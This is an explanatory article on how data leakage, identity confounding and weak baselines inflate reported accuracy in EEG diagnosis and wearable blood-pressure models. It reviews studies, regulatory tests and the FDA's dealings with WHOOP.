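Studies that try to detect brain disease from EEG rarely have close to the 336,000 recordings in CODE-15%. Many have fewer than a hundred people, too few to train a neural network with one example per person. Researchers therefore cut every recording into segments of a few seconds and treat each segment as a separate example. If they divide the segments between the training and test sets at random, nearly everyone ends up in both sets, and a network can score well by recognizing people.

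### How a random split gives away the diagnosis

Suppose a study has a five-minute EEG from each of 100 people, half of them with Alzheimer's disease. Cutting the recordings into two-second segments gives 150 examples per person, or 15,000 in all. If a random tenth of the segments becomes the test set, it will contain about 15 from each person, and the training set will contain the other 135. All 150 of a person's segments have the same label, because the diagnosis applies to the person.

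During training, the network can reduce its errors by finding features that the EEGs of Alzheimer's patients share, but it is much easier to learn to recognise each person's EEG and match it to the right label. The anatomy of the head, the exact position of the electrodes and the person's own brain rhythms hardly change in five minutes, so segments from one person resemble each other more than they resemble anyone else's. Each test segment then has about 135 similar segments from the same person in the training set, all with the correct label. The network can approach 100% accuracy without learning anything about Alzheimer's disease, and it will then have no basis for classifying a new patient.

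Wang, Li and colleagues, in *What Causes Performance Degradation in Cross-Subject EEG Classification?*, tested this explanation on recordings of 50 people, some with Parkinson's disease and some healthy. A network identified which person a segment came from with an F1 score of 98.6%. The researchers then shuffled the diagnoses among the people, so that each person still had one label but the labels were unrelated to Parkinson's disease. With a random split of segments, the network scored 98.2% on the shuffled labels and 98.4% on the real ones.

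The remedy is a subject-disjoint split, which puts all of a person's segments in either the training set or the test set. With this split, the score on the shuffled labels fell to 49.6%, about what guessing gives, and the score on the real diagnoses fell to 67.7%. The network was also trained to tell whether the same people were responding to a common or a rare stimulus, and the type of split hardly mattered for this task. The F1 score was 65.3% under the random split and 64.4% under the subject-disjoint one. Everyone had responded to both kinds of stimulus, so recognising the person didn't help. The danger is greatest when each person has only one label, as in most studies that diagnose a disease.

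### How much it inflates published results

*Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG* (Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect with networks taken unchanged from earlier publications. For Alzheimer's disease, the study used recordings of 49 patients with dementia and 49 people who complained of memory trouble but had no measurable impairment. Accuracy was 99.8% when two-second segments were split at random and 53.0% when whole people were held out. The 95% confidence interval for the second figure ran from 43% to 65%, so the network may have learned nothing useful.

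They also trained a network to find seizures in recordings of 14 people with epilepsy. The drop was smaller, from 79.1% to 65.1%, because each patient's recording contains both labels. A random split still raises the score, since the network can learn what a particular patient's seizures look like, and segments of one seizure may fall in both the training and test sets.

Later studies found similar drops in other disorders and with other kinds of model. *Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning* (Aggul, 2026) used a random forest on 252 hand-designed features, so the problem isn't limited to deep networks. *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection* (Racz and Csukly, 2026) tested several methods on three schizophrenia datasets. One method was REVE, a foundation model, which is a network first trained on a large unlabelled collection and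 then adapted to a particular task. Its accuracy was on average 22.5 percentage points higher with the random split.

| Study | Task | People | Measure | Random segments | Whole people held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookshire and colleagues | Alzheimer's disease | 98 | accuracy | 99.8% | 53.0% |
| Brookshire and colleagues | seizures | 14 | accuracy | 79.1% | 65.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | Parkinson's disease | 50 | F1 score | 98.4% | 67.7% |
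| Aggul | attention deficit disorder (ADHD) | 121 | balanced accuracy | 95.6% | 61.0% |
| Aggul | Parkinson's disease | 149 | balanced accuracy | 92.0% | 56.2% |
| Racz and Csukly, REVE | schizophrenia, largest drop | 77 | accuracy | 88.8% | 59.4% |

Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on sick people and the accuracy on healthy people, so guessing gives 50% even when one group is larger. The inflation varies a good deal. In one of the schizophrenia datasets, an image-recognition network that Racz and Csukly adapted to EEG lost only 4 points, which could be due to chance.

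This fault is common. Of the 63 deep-learning studies that Brookshire and colleagues found, only 17 clearly avoided it. Their search was not exhaustive, and they counted a study as splitting segments at random if it described segments but never mentioned splitting the data by person. *Computer-assisted analysis of routine EEG to identify hidden biomarkers of epilepsy*, a systematic review, found that only eight of its studies (22%) had at least one analysis free of leakage. Studies of wearable sensors have the same problem.

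For schizophrenia, Racz and Csukly found leakage in 74 of 119 published evaluations and none in 25, and could not tell for the other 20. The median of the best reported accuracies was 97% with leakage and 86% without. The two groups of studies also differ in other ways, but six papers tried splits with and without leakage on the same data, and their average accuracy fell from 99% to 88%. Even 88% may be too high, because the comparison did not account for leakage from feature selection.

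### Choices made with the test people in view

A researcher may calculate hundreds of features and keep those that best separate patients from controls in the whole dataset before dividing the people into training and test sets. The people in the test set have then influenced the choice of features, even though nobody appears in both sets. Racz and Csukly isolated this effect by giving each person a single averaged set of features. Choosing the features before the split raised accuracy by 8.7 points on average. The effect was negligible in another of their analyses, which kept half of the features instead of only ten.

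The choice of when to stop training can leak information in the same way. A network changes with every pass through the training data, and developers usually keep the version that does best on some held-out people. If they also report that score, they are reporting the best of many attempts. *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning* (Del Pup, Zanola and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of dividing the data in more than 100,000 trained models, covering Parkinson's disease, Alzheimer's disease and hand movements. It recommends a nested design with three separate groups of people: one to train the network, one to decide when to stop, and one to test it. Researchers then repeat this with different people in each group. The paper found that without the separate test group, comparisons between networks tend to favour larger ones that overfit the people used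 for stopping.

Cutting recordings into more segments doesn't make the test more precise. Aggul had 15,014 segments from the ADHD study, but they came from only 121 children. The highest balanced accuracy of any network was 73%, with a 95% confidence interval of 66% to 80%. Treating the segments as independent would have given a far narrower, misleading interval.

### The same stress data under two splits

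*From Theory to Application* (2025) adapted LaBraM, a foundation model trained on about 2,500 hours of EEG, to a stress dataset recorded in a classroom while a class was in session. Participants filled in a questionnaire on stress, anxiety and depression, then sat for five minutes with their eyes open. The best balanced accuracy was 0.9047.

Lin, Wu and Jung (2026), in *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models*, point out that the same people appeared in the training and test sets, and that 0.9047 was the best result from four random splits; the worst was 0.67. Their version of the dataset has 70 recordings from 17 people, including 14 whose stress label never changed. A network that recognised the person could therefore usually give the correct label.

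When no person's data was in both the training and test sets, the foundation models LaBraM, CBraMod and REVE scored between 0.43 and 0.50. Five simpler models did little better, at 0.48 to 0.55. None of these results is clearly different from guessing, and with 17 people a score somewhat below 0.5 isn't surprising.

Lin and colleagues used each foundation model's standard training settings without tuning them for this dataset, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled. Tuning might recover a few points, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 40. Tzyy-Ping Jung co-wrote both papers, so this is not a hostile reanalysis.

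### Why holding out people is not enough

A subject-disjoint split prevents a network from scoring well by remembering individuals, but the network can still use traits that several people share. For example, in the Alzheimer's data of Brookshire and colleagues, the patients were 74 years old on average and the comparison group 64. A network that could estimate age from an EEG might have classified many of the held-out people correctly without detecting Alzheimer's disease. The network in that study evidently failed to do even this, but a better one might succeed. In a group of a few dozen people, some trait will often correlate with the diagnosis by chance.

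A good score on new people could come from a sign of the disease, from stable personal traits that happen to correlate with the diagnosis in that group, or from both. Lin and colleagues call this ambiguity the Identity Trap. They ran the three foundation models on four datasets, before any training on the labels, to see how strongly the models' output was related to identity.

A foundation model turns each five-second window of EEG into a list of 200 or 512 numbers. Lin and colleagues measured how much of the variation in these lists lies between people:

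share = Σₛ nₛ‖x̄ₛ − x̄‖² / Σᵢ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²

Here xᵢ is the list for one window, x̄ₛ is the average for person s, nₛ is the number of windows from that person, and x̄ is the average over all windows. The share is 0 if everyone has the same average and 1 if each person's windows are all identical. They calculated the same share for the two labels. Each range below covers the three models.

| Dataset | People | Labels within a person | Share between people | Share between labels | People's share relative to random numbers |
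|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest or mental arithmetic | 36 | both | 27–30% | 1–2% | 13–15 times |
| Rested or sleep-deprived | 36 | both | 31–39% | 0.5–2% | 37–47 times |
| Alzheimer's disease or healthy | 65 | one | 46–59% | 5–7% | 70–89 times |
| High or normal stress | 14 | one | 18–21% | 1–3% | 63–71 times |

The paper emphasises the last column, in which identity accounts for 13 to 89 times as much variation as it would in random numbers. With S people and N windows, identity would account for about (S − 1)/(N − 1) of the variation in random numbers, so cutting the same recordings into more windows lowers this baseline and raises the multiple. The stress dataset has the smallest share of variation between people but one of the largest multiples, because it has 4,421 windows from only 14 people. The percentages are a better guide, and they still show far more variation between people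 than between labels.

Further training on the labels increased the share between people in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, by 10 to 63 points. The share between labels rose consistently only for mental arithmetic and Alzheimer's disease, the two tasks for which earlier research had established an EEG marker. For Alzheimer's disease, both shares must rise somewhat if the model learns anything, because whatever separates patients from healthy people also separates one person from another.

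Lin and colleagues traced part of the identity information to the background of the EEG spectrum. Power falls as frequency rises, roughly as 1/f raised to some exponent, and rhythms such as the alpha rhythm appear as peaks above this slope. The slope's steepness and height differ between people and stay fairly stable across sessions. The researchers fitted the slope, divided it out of each recording, and tested how well a simple classifier could still identify people from the models' output. Its accuracy fell by 9 to 19 points for LaBraM and CBraMod. Removing the peaks instead made almost no difference, so the processing itself did not cause the drop.

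But much of the identity information remained after removing the 1/f background. For LaBraM on the arithmetic data, the classifier's accuracy fell from 88% to 69%, compared with 3% for guessing among 36 people. For REVE, removing the background made almost no difference. The 1/f slope is one of several features that identify a person, and its importance depends on the model.

In a last experiment, they erased the directions in the models' output that separate one person's average from another's. Balanced accuracy on the arithmetic data rose by 6 to 12 points. LaBraM reached 0.875, a little above the 0.847 of a simple classifier on hand-designed features, which had beaten all three foundation models before the erasure. This is good evidence that differences between people were obscuring the signal. It isn't evidence of a shortcut, because everyone in that dataset was recorded both at rest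 and during arithmetic, so identity could not have predicted the label. The experiment can't be done where each person has only one label, because erasing every difference between people would erase the diagnosis too.

The study shows that identity is highly decodable from these models and can interfere with the task. It doesn't demonstrate that identity inflated a score on new people. On the stress data, the models had no good score that identity could have inflated. On the Alzheimer's data, they scored 0.75 to 0.81 on held-out people, but the experiments can't show how much of that came from the disease.

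The groups are also small (17 to 65 people), and each combination of label type and known or unknown marker has only one main dataset. The contrast between tasks with and without an established marker therefore rests on four datasets, even though the paper counts 12 combinations. Lin and colleagues recommend recording each person in both states whenever the label can change. For a fixed diagnosis such as dementia, they suggest checking that the features a model uses match an independently established sign of the disease.

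### When the leak comes from time

Recording people in both states introduces another risk, because a person's EEG also drifts during a session. In 2017, Spampinato and colleagues reported that a network could tell from less than half a second of EEG which of 40 kinds of object someone was looking at. It was right 82.9% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing. Six volunteers each saw 50 pictures of every kind, for half a second per picture. The experiment used a block design, in which all 50 pictures of one kind appeared in a single 25-second run, followed by a 10-second blank screen.

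The random split put pictures from the same run into both the training and the test set. Slow changes in the EEG, for instance from skin potentials, give each run its own baseline. A network could therefore identify the run, and from it the kind of object, without detecting any response to the pictures.

Li, Johansen and colleagues (2018), in *Training on the test set?*, argued that this had happened. On the original data, some classifiers exceeded 90% accuracy using a single EEG sample taken at a random moment while the picture was on the screen. A response to a picture unfolds over time, so one instant should not have been enough. They then recorded a new volunteer viewing the pictures in the original runs and again in random order. Several classifiers were nearly perfect on the first recording when slow components were left in the signal, but all were at chance on the second.

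In their most telling test, they used the random-order recording and gave every picture in a run the same arbitrary label, whatever it showed. Accuracy returned to nearly 100%, evidently because the classifiers could recognize the run.

The original team disputed this explanation of their result in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues, 2020). They conceded that slow activity had inflated the 83%, but reported about 50% after filtering it out. They blamed Li and colleagues' sessions, which lasted over 23 minutes, apparently without breaks, compared with about four minutes in the original study. A tired volunteer might stop responding to the pictures, leaving mostly drift in the signal. To test for drift in their own data, they tried to match the EEG from the blank screens between runs to the neighbouring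 run. They also repeated the random-order experiment with six people and gave each run an arbitrary label. Accuracy was only slightly above chance in both tests.

These results are a reasonable objection to the claim that drift explains everything in the original data, but they don't validate the original finding. The 50% accuracy still comes from a split that puts data from each run in both the training and test sets, and filtering out slow drift may not remove other differences between runs, such as alertness or muscle tension. When Palazzo and colleagues used the correct labels on their own random-order recordings, accuracy was at chance. They may be right that rapidly changing pictures produce weaker responses, but even then, neither team has shown that a network can recognize the 40 kinds of object when the recording time doesn't reveal the category.

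Splitting these data differently can't fix the problem, because each volunteer saw each kind of object in only one run. Holding out that run would leave no examples of that kind from that person to train on. When Li and colleagues held out whole people, accuracy fell to chance, but that may only be because different brains respond differently. A better experiment would show each kind of object in several separate runs, or show the pictures in mixed order.

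### When the leak comes from repeated pictures

Showing pictures in random order removes the link with time, but a classifier may still recognize a particular picture. EEG is so noisy that researchers often show each picture dozens of times. If some repeats go into the training set and others into the test set, a classifier can learn the response to one photograph of a dog and appear to have learned the response to dogs in general.

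Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind (2024), in *Learning Exemplar Representations in Single-Trial EEG Category Decoding*, tested this with meaningless categories. One of their datasets has recordings of ten people who each saw 72 pictures 72 times in random order. The pictures belong to six real categories, including human faces, animal bodies and fruit. The researchers made 12 false categories, each with one picture from every real category, so that no meaningful difference separated them. All six classifiers did better than the 8.3% accuracy expected from guessing, and the best reached 16.7%.

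In a second dataset, with 23 pictures in each of five false categories, the best accuracy was 30.6%, compared with 20% for guessing, so using more pictures per category doesn't remove the problem. Kilgallen and colleagues found 12 earlier studies that had decoded categories from the first dataset without mentioning this kind of leakage. They did not rerun those studies' models, so the size of the error in the published figures is unknown. Keeping all repeats of a picture on the same side of the split prevents this leakage.

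### When the leak comes from the site

Hospitals can recreate the block design on a larger scale by recording patients during one period and healthy controls during another. Wong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CRCC*, deliberately kept one group recorded this way in a study of depression. Their dataset has 416 patients and 411 controls from seven sites, mostly recorded with the same type of EEG device.

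| Site | Patients | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 148 |
| 1 | 92 | 40 |
| 2 | 0 | 186 |
| 3 | 70 | 2 |
| 4 | 216 | 3 |
| 5 | 28 | 32 |
| 6 | 10 | 0 |

Giving everyone the more common label at their site would achieve a balanced accuracy of 0.91 on these numbers, without using any EEG. If either Site 1 or Site 5 were left out, this rule would do better on the remaining sites. A subject-disjoint split within those sites can't expose this shortcut, because new people from Site 4 are nearly all patients too.

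Wong and colleagues used Sites 1 and 5 to test models on a site absent from training. Although the sites used the same equipment, the best of three existing methods averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.80 on new people from the training sites but only 0.53 at the unseen site. Their own method, CRCC, discourages the network from using site information, and its balanced accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.63.

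Differences in severity could explain part of such a drop, but probably not at Site 1. Its patients were more severely depressed than those elsewhere, according to the available ratings, which should have made them easier to detect. However, staff at Site 1 recorded patients and controls in separate batches. Wong and colleagues found that the Site 1 patients stood apart from the rest of the data in a simple network's output, and warned that this could inflate the score there. They trust Site 5 more because its staff alternated between patients and controls under the same conditions. CRCC scored 0.56 there with eyes open and 0.67 with eyes closed, but with only 60 people, neither figure is precise.

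The paper also shows how much the choice of stopping point can matter. The CRCC results above come from versions of the network chosen by their performance on people from the training sites. When Wong and colleagues instead picked the version that did best at the unseen site, balanced accuracy there rose from 0.56–0.67 to 0.76–0.82. Reporting only the second range would have made the method look close to solving the problem.

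### Choosing what to hold out

Developers should hold out whichever unit will be new when the model is in use. In each case below, they should choose features, settings and the stopping point without looking at the test data.

| Intended use | What to hold out | What a good score still cannot exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Finding seizures in patients who have already supplied labelled recordings | Whole later sessions from the same patients | Failure on new patients |
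| Diagnosing new patients at a clinic that supplied training data | Whole people | Age, recording dates or other factors that go with the diagnosis at that clinic |
| Diagnosing patients at other hospitals | Whole sites, each with both patients and controls | Cues common to all the sites, such as a drug that only the patients take |
| Detecting a changing state, such as sleepiness, in new people | Whole people, each with recordings in both states | Drift during the session, if one state always came first |
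| Decoding what kind of object someone sees | Whole runs and all repeats of a picture, plus whole people if the users will be new | Simple features of the pictures, such as brightness, that go with the category |

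## Comparing wearable-sensor models with baselines that ignore the signal

A model can predict accurately for new people even if the sensor adds little to its accuracy. For example, a wristband that estimates blood pressure may also be given the time of day and its owner's age, sex, weight and last cuff reading, which predict blood pressure fairly well without any pulse signal. To measure what the sensor adds, a developer can build a second model from those facts alone, test both models on the same people, and attribute only the difference in accuracy to the sensor.

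*Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Wearable Blood Pressure Monitoring in Resource-Limited Settings*, a review, recommends baselines that use only the calibration reading, the population average, demographics or the time of day. A baseline that uses only wear time is also worth adding, because people who feel ill may leave the watch on its charger, and a model can then learn to detect gaps in the data. Another worth adding uses only the wearer's identity and predicts the label or average value that person had in the training data.

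The baseline should use the same model type, training and test split, and tuning effort as the full model. Otherwise a weak baseline makes the sensor look more useful than it is. Developers should also calculate the improvement for each person and base the confidence interval on people rather than readings.

Heart rate needs a separate baseline because it comes from the pulse signal, but a device that uses only heart rate doesn't need the shape of the pulse wave. In *Beyond the Cuff*, Sola, Arderiu and colleagues used 668,080 paired cuff and wrist readings from 32,152 users of a monitor made by their employer, Aktiia. They compared two models that used the PPG waveform with four that didn't. Those four used heart rate alone; age alone; age, sex and body mass index; or all four variables.

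### How calibration can make a device look accurate

An inflatable cuff measures the pressure at which blood flow in the arm stops and then returns, while PPG measures changes in light. *Continuous Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation Using PPG* (2026) explains that a cuffless device must infer pressure from the shape or timing of the pulse wave, which also depends on the stiffness of the arteries, the tension in their walls, and the sensor's contact with the skin. The same pulse wave can therefore correspond to different pressures in different people.

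Many devices get around this by calibration. The user takes one or more cuff readings at the start, and the device then estimates how far the pressure has moved from them:

estimated pressure = calibration reading + estimated change

A device that always estimates zero change in blood pressure ignores its sensor. Its accuracy depends on how much the wearer's pressure changes. In this invented example, the calibration reading is 128 millimetres of mercury (mmHg), and all values are systolic pressures, the higher of the two numbers in a blood pressure reading.

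| Reading | Cuff, quiet day | Error of repeating 128 | Cuff, active day | Error of repeating 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126 | +2 | 112 | +16 |
| 2 | 131 | −3 | 129 | −1 |
| 3 | 129 | −1 | 152 | −24 |
| 4 | 125 | +3 | 145 | −17 |
| 5 | 130 | −2 | 108 | +20 |
| Average size of error | | 2.2 | | 15.6 |

On the quiet day, the device appears better than most cuffs. On the active day it is useless, but its mean error is only −1.2 mmHg because its errors nearly cancel. A low mean error is therefore weak evidence that a device tracks blood pressure.

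Correlation can also mislead when a study pools many people. Suppose a device simply repeats each wearer's calibration reading. Those readings vary between people with a standard deviation of 15 mmHg, and later cuff readings differ from them by an unrelated amount with a standard deviation of 5 mmHg. The correlation between the device's output and the later cuff readings is then 15 / √(15² + 5²), or about 0.95, even though the device missed every change in blood pressure.

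Frequent recalibration makes this worse. In *Context-Augmented, Session-Calibrated Blood Pressure Tracking from Photoplethysmography*, Adewumi and Oladunni (2026) analyzed one of their own earlier improvements, which had reduced the average systolic error for 168 people from 7.97 to 5.90 mmHg. About 84% of the gain came from measuring change from the most recent cuff reading, sometimes only minutes old, instead of the first ones. *Change Point–Aware Evaluation and Re-Calibration of PPG-Based Blood Pressure Estimation* (2026) similarly argues that the usual tests can hide how models behave when pressure changes abruptly, which is when an estimate matters most.

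### What the pulse signal added in the Aurora data

Microsoft Research's Aurora Project is the largest public test of this question. Mieloszyk, Twede and colleagues recorded 1,125 people in the laboratory, some of whom also wore the sensors through an ordinary day (*A Comparison of Wearable Tonometry, Photoplethysmography, and Electrocardiography for Cuffless Measurement*). They compared models based on PPG, ECG and tonometry (a sensor pressed against the artery at the wrist) with what they called challenging baselines.

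Mieloszyk and colleagues reported that tonometry did better than the baselines, though usable tonometry data were limited. Its systolic error in the laboratory had a mean of 0.32 mmHg and a standard deviation of 9.8 mmHg. A later review by Mukkamala and coauthors in *Hypertension*, as quoted by the medical news site MDedge, found that devices based on pulse-wave analysis were "of no additional value" compared with a baseline model. The two papers disagree mainly about tonometry, since Mieloszyk and colleagues did not claim in their abstract that PPG beat the baselines.

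Later papers differ on which inputs the baseline used. *Optical methods for cuffless blood pressure measurements* says it used the initial calibration and the time of day, while *Evaluation of Alysis-001 cuffless blood pressure estimation algorithm* describes it as using only demographic data. The baseline with calibration would be much harder to beat for a device that also gets a calibration reading, so a claim that a model "beat the baseline" means little unless it lists the baseline's inputs.

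Adewumi and Oladunni measured how much PPG contributes to blood pressure prediction. They used 653 Aurora participants who each had three initial cuff readings, and predicted 7,879 later readings, some taken within 44 minutes of calibration and others 21 to 33 hours afterwards. They trained the same kind of model on different sets of inputs, tested it on people excluded from training, and gave each person equal weight. The table shows the average error size in mmHg. Diastolic pressure is the lower number in a reading.

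| What the predictor uses | Systolic | Diastolic |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the calibration readings, repeated unchanged | 9.79 | 6.77 |
| Calibration and elapsed time | 8.43 | 6.47 |
| Calibration, elapsed time and PPG | 8.11 | 6.26 |
| Calibration, elapsed time, posture and activity | 7.92 | 6.26 |
| All of these | 7.71 | 6.13 |

Adding PPG to a model that already had every other input reduced the systolic error by only 0.21 mmHg (95% CI 0.11 to 0.32). Starting with three cuff readings instead of one reduced the error of simply repeating the calibration by 0.76 mmHg, more than three times as much.

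PPG appears much more useful when it is added before the other inputs. In models without elapsed time, posture or activity, adding PPG reduced the systolic error from 10.02 to 8.97 mmHg, about five times the improvement above. Most of the information PPG supplied was therefore also available from the clock and the activity label. A likely reason is that exercise raises both heart rate and blood pressure, so a model can detect exercise from the pulse.

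Elapsed time since calibration probably helps so much because it gave some indication of what the volunteer was doing. The Aurora sessions had separate phases, including rest and exercise. Similarly, recording time in the EEG block design revealed the kind of picture on the screen. People outside the laboratory don't follow the session schedule, so this part of the accuracy may disappear there.

The baseline is arguably too strong, because the researchers supplied the posture and activity labels, which a real watch would have to infer. But even compared with the baseline that uses just calibration and elapsed time, adding PPG reduces the error by only 0.32 mmHg. In later experiments, Adewumi and Oladunni removed the labels and added accelerometer data and a history of earlier sensor readings. The error fell to 7.30 mmHg, so better use of a watch's sensors may help somewhat. They treat this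 result as exploratory because they had reused the same dataset many times.

They also tested a separate model on 227 people during surgery, when blood pressure can change a lot. Repeating the calibration value gave an average systolic error of 25.3 mmHg. A model using calibration, time, age, sex and history of high blood pressure reduced this to 15.8 mmHg, and combining its predictions with those from PPG reduced it to 15.4 mmHg. Here, too, nearly all of the improvement came from information other than the PPG signal.

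### Tests that a repeated calibration reading would fail

The standards only partly address this problem. IEEE 1708, a standard for wearable cuffless devices, dates from 2014, before the Aurora results. The European Society of Hypertension's 2023 recommendations were a response to those results, according to *Evaluation of Alysis-001 cuffless blood pressure estimation algorithm*, and require a device to show that it can track changes in blood pressure.

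The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a similar approach in its draft guidance *Cuffless Non-invasive Blood Pressure Measuring Devices*, issued for comment in January 2026. The guidance recommends three tests. A static test checks accuracy shortly after setup. For devices that use a calibration reading, a stability test checks whether accuracy lasts for the whole period stated on the label, such as 28 days, and a change test checks accuracy after blood pressure rises or falls. A device should pass each test separately, with a mean error within ±5 mmHg and a standard deviation below 8 mmHg. A further criterion lowers the standard deviation limit as the mean error grows.

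A device that repeats its calibration reading could easily pass the static test, because a seated person's blood pressure changes little in a few minutes. It might also pass the stability test in people whose resting pressure is steady. It should fail the change test, for which the draft requires at least 30% of systolic readings to be at least 15 mmHg above the calibration reading and at least 30% to be at least 15 mmHg below it. Even if 30% were exactly 15 mmHg above, 30% exactly 15 mmHg below and the rest unchanged, the errors would have a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 15²), or 11.6 mmHg, which exceeds the limit of 8 mmHg.

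The draft's requirement for separate tests matters for the same reason. If a company pooled the three tests, many easy readings at rest could hide poor performance after a change.

A device could still pass the change test by tracking something related to pressure. If the study raises pressure through exercise, a device that detects exertion from heart rate and movement may do well but miss a change caused by a drug. The draft partly covers this by listing people on drugs that act on the blood vessels as a special group and typically recommending at least 85 additional participants for it. It sets limits on error but doesn't recommend comparing the device with a signal-free baseline.

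The FDA accepts IEEE 1708 only in part. In its draft, it rejects the standard's measurement method and says the acceptance limits lack statistical justification. It instead recommends the corresponding parts of ISO 81060-2, the standard for automated cuffs. For devices that measure continuously, it recommends ISO 81060-3, which compares their readings with those from a pressure line inside an artery.

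The Aurora results do not come close to meeting these limits. The main model that Adewumi and Oladunni built had a mean systolic error of 0.04 mmHg, but the standard deviation was 11.0 mmHg, and 13% of its readings were wrong by more than 15 mmHg. The Aurora readings include exercise, unlike those in the FDA's tests. The FDA's press officer, Jeremy Kahn, told MDedge that the agency's testing differs from Aurora's, and that a calibrated device must be shown to stay accurate for a specified period.

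### When a blood pressure feature counts as wellness

Those tests apply to medical devices, but a US company can now offer a wrist blood pressure estimate without submitting it as a medical device. The change followed a dispute over Blood Pressure Insights, a feature of WHOOP's fitness band that estimates the wearer's systolic and diastolic pressure each day.

FDA's *Warning Letter* (2025), dated 14 July, said that WHOOP's blood pressure feature was an unauthorised medical device. WHOOP had argued that the feature only encouraged a healthy lifestyle, a purpose that US law exempts. The FDA replied that a blood pressure estimate is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, regardless of any disclaimers. It also disagreed that the feature was low-risk, because a falsely low reading could reassure someone with high blood pressure and delay treatment. The letter presents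 no test of the feature's accuracy.

In mid-August, Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025) reported that WHOOP would not disable its blood pressure feature, BPI. Cardiovascular Business' *Wearable tech company pushes back after warning from FDA* quoted the company's public reply: "BPI is a wellness feature, not a medical device." According to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, the FDA repeated its position in a September safety notice, which said that blood pressure devices do not qualify for its wellness policy.

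Four months later, FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), issued on 6 January, changed the policy. It says the agency may treat an optical blood pressure estimate as a wellness product if the estimate is solely for wellness and comes with no medical claims. One of its examples is a wrist device that estimates blood pressure by PPG, "provided the product has validated values for blood pressure". On 17 June, Krueger (2026), in *Closeout Letter*, told WHOOP that the FDA did not intend to enforce device requirements for the feature "as modified". The letter mentions changes to the product and its labelling but doesn't describe them, and it doesn't cover future modifications. This decision not to enforce the requirements is not a finding that the readings are accurate.

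The guidance gives the manufacturer's own testing and peer-reviewed literature as examples of how a feature can be "validated", but it specifies no error limit, no test of whether estimates track changes, and no comparison with a baseline that ignores the signal. It also states that falling under the policy doesn't establish that a product is safe or effective. A feature based largely on age, weight and a past cuff reading could produce plausible numbers for most people, and ordinary accuracy figures might not reveal how little it relied on the sensor.

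SGB Media reports that WHOOP trained its model on more than 32,000 nights of sleep from over 11,000 members and validated it against clinical readings. With about three nights per member, most of the variation in the training data is probably between people rather than within one person over time. A useful validation would therefore report how well the model tracks changes in each member's blood pressure, compared with a predictor that uses only that member's age, sex, size and any earlier cuff reading.

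### Separating disease from recognition of the wearer

Phones and wristbands often collect hundreds of recordings from each person, so the leakage found in EEG studies can occur here too. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, tested its effect on a public dataset of phone movement data and in a simulation. Splitting the data by recording instead of by person often made the models look far more accurate than they were. They also reviewed studies that used phones, accelerometers or other wearables to predict clinical outcomes, and found that almost half had split the data by recording.

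The same fault can persist in newer work on cuffless blood pressure estimation. *Benchmarking and Enhancing PPG-Based Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation Methods* (2026) warns that several reports emphasise calibrated tests or put the same people in training and test sets, which can hide poor results on new people.

Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, showed how to measure the effect in a model that somebody has already tested with the wrong split. They called it identity confounding. The method is a permutation test, which compares the real result with results on shuffled labels:

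1. Train and test the model with the original split by recording, and note its AUROC.
2. Shuffle the diagnoses among the people. All of one person's recordings must keep the same label, so that the model can still score well by recognising that person.
3. Train and test again on the shuffled labels, and repeat this many times to get a range of AUROCs.

If the model couldn't recognise individual wearers, the shuffled AUROCs would average about 0.5. If they average 0.85, recognising the wearer is enough to reach 0.85 on these data. The real AUROC is evidence of a disease signal only if it lies clearly above the shuffled range. Shuffling the labels separately for each recording would break the link between person and label, returning the average to 0.5 even for a model that recognised everyone.

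Chaibub Neto and colleagues applied the test to several digital health datasets, including phone recordings from people with and without Parkinson's disease, and found that identity confounding was a serious problem. Wang and colleagues used the same idea in their EEG experiment, in which a network did almost as well on shuffled labels as on real ones.

That EEG result also shows a limit of the test. When a model scores close to 100% just by recognizing people, a disease signal can barely raise the score, so researchers can't use the test to tell whether one exists, but they can use a subject-disjoint split. Neither method rules out that the model relies on traits the patients share, such as age. Shuffling labels only among people of similar age and sex, or adding the age-and-sex baseline, can reduce this problem.

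### What matching did to COVID-19 cough detection

During the pandemic, several research groups reported that AI could detect COVID-19 from recordings of coughs or speech. *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening over simple symptoms checkers* (Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 67,842 people in the United Kingdom, 23,514 of whom had a positive laboratory test. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.846 before the researchers corrected for differences between participants with and without COVID-19.

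Many of the participants came through the national testing service, which people often used because they felt ill. Others came from a survey of the general population. Infected participants were therefore much more likely to have symptoms, and a classifier could do well by detecting audible signs of any illness. When the researchers matched infected with uninfected people on recorded factors such as symptoms, the AUROC fell to 0.619 (95% confidence interval 0.594 to 0.644).

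Matching on symptoms could remove a real sign of the disease, since COVID-19 causes coughing, but a screening service can get that information by asking people. In practical settings, the researchers found that predictions from reported symptoms did better than the audio classifiers. The 0.619 that remains after matching could come from the infection or from differences that nobody recorded.

### Foundation models need the same baselines

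The output of a PPG foundation model can contain a lot of information about who the wearer is. Gustafsson, Gu and colleagues (*SignalMC-MED*, 2026) compared seven foundation models and hand-designed features on ten-minute ECG and PPG recordings from 22,256 emergency department visits. They left each model unchanged and trained only a simple predictor on its output, keeping patients in the test set out of training. None of the foundation models had previously been trained on this dataset.

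From PPG alone, the best model predicted age with a correlation of 0.78 to true age, and sex with an AUROC of 0.76. For nine groups of earlier diagnoses, including heart failure and kidney disease, its average AUROC was 0.70. Many of these conditions are more common in older people, so some of that 0.70 may come from age. All eight approaches in the comparison use the signal, so the results don't show how well a predictor with only age and sex would have done.

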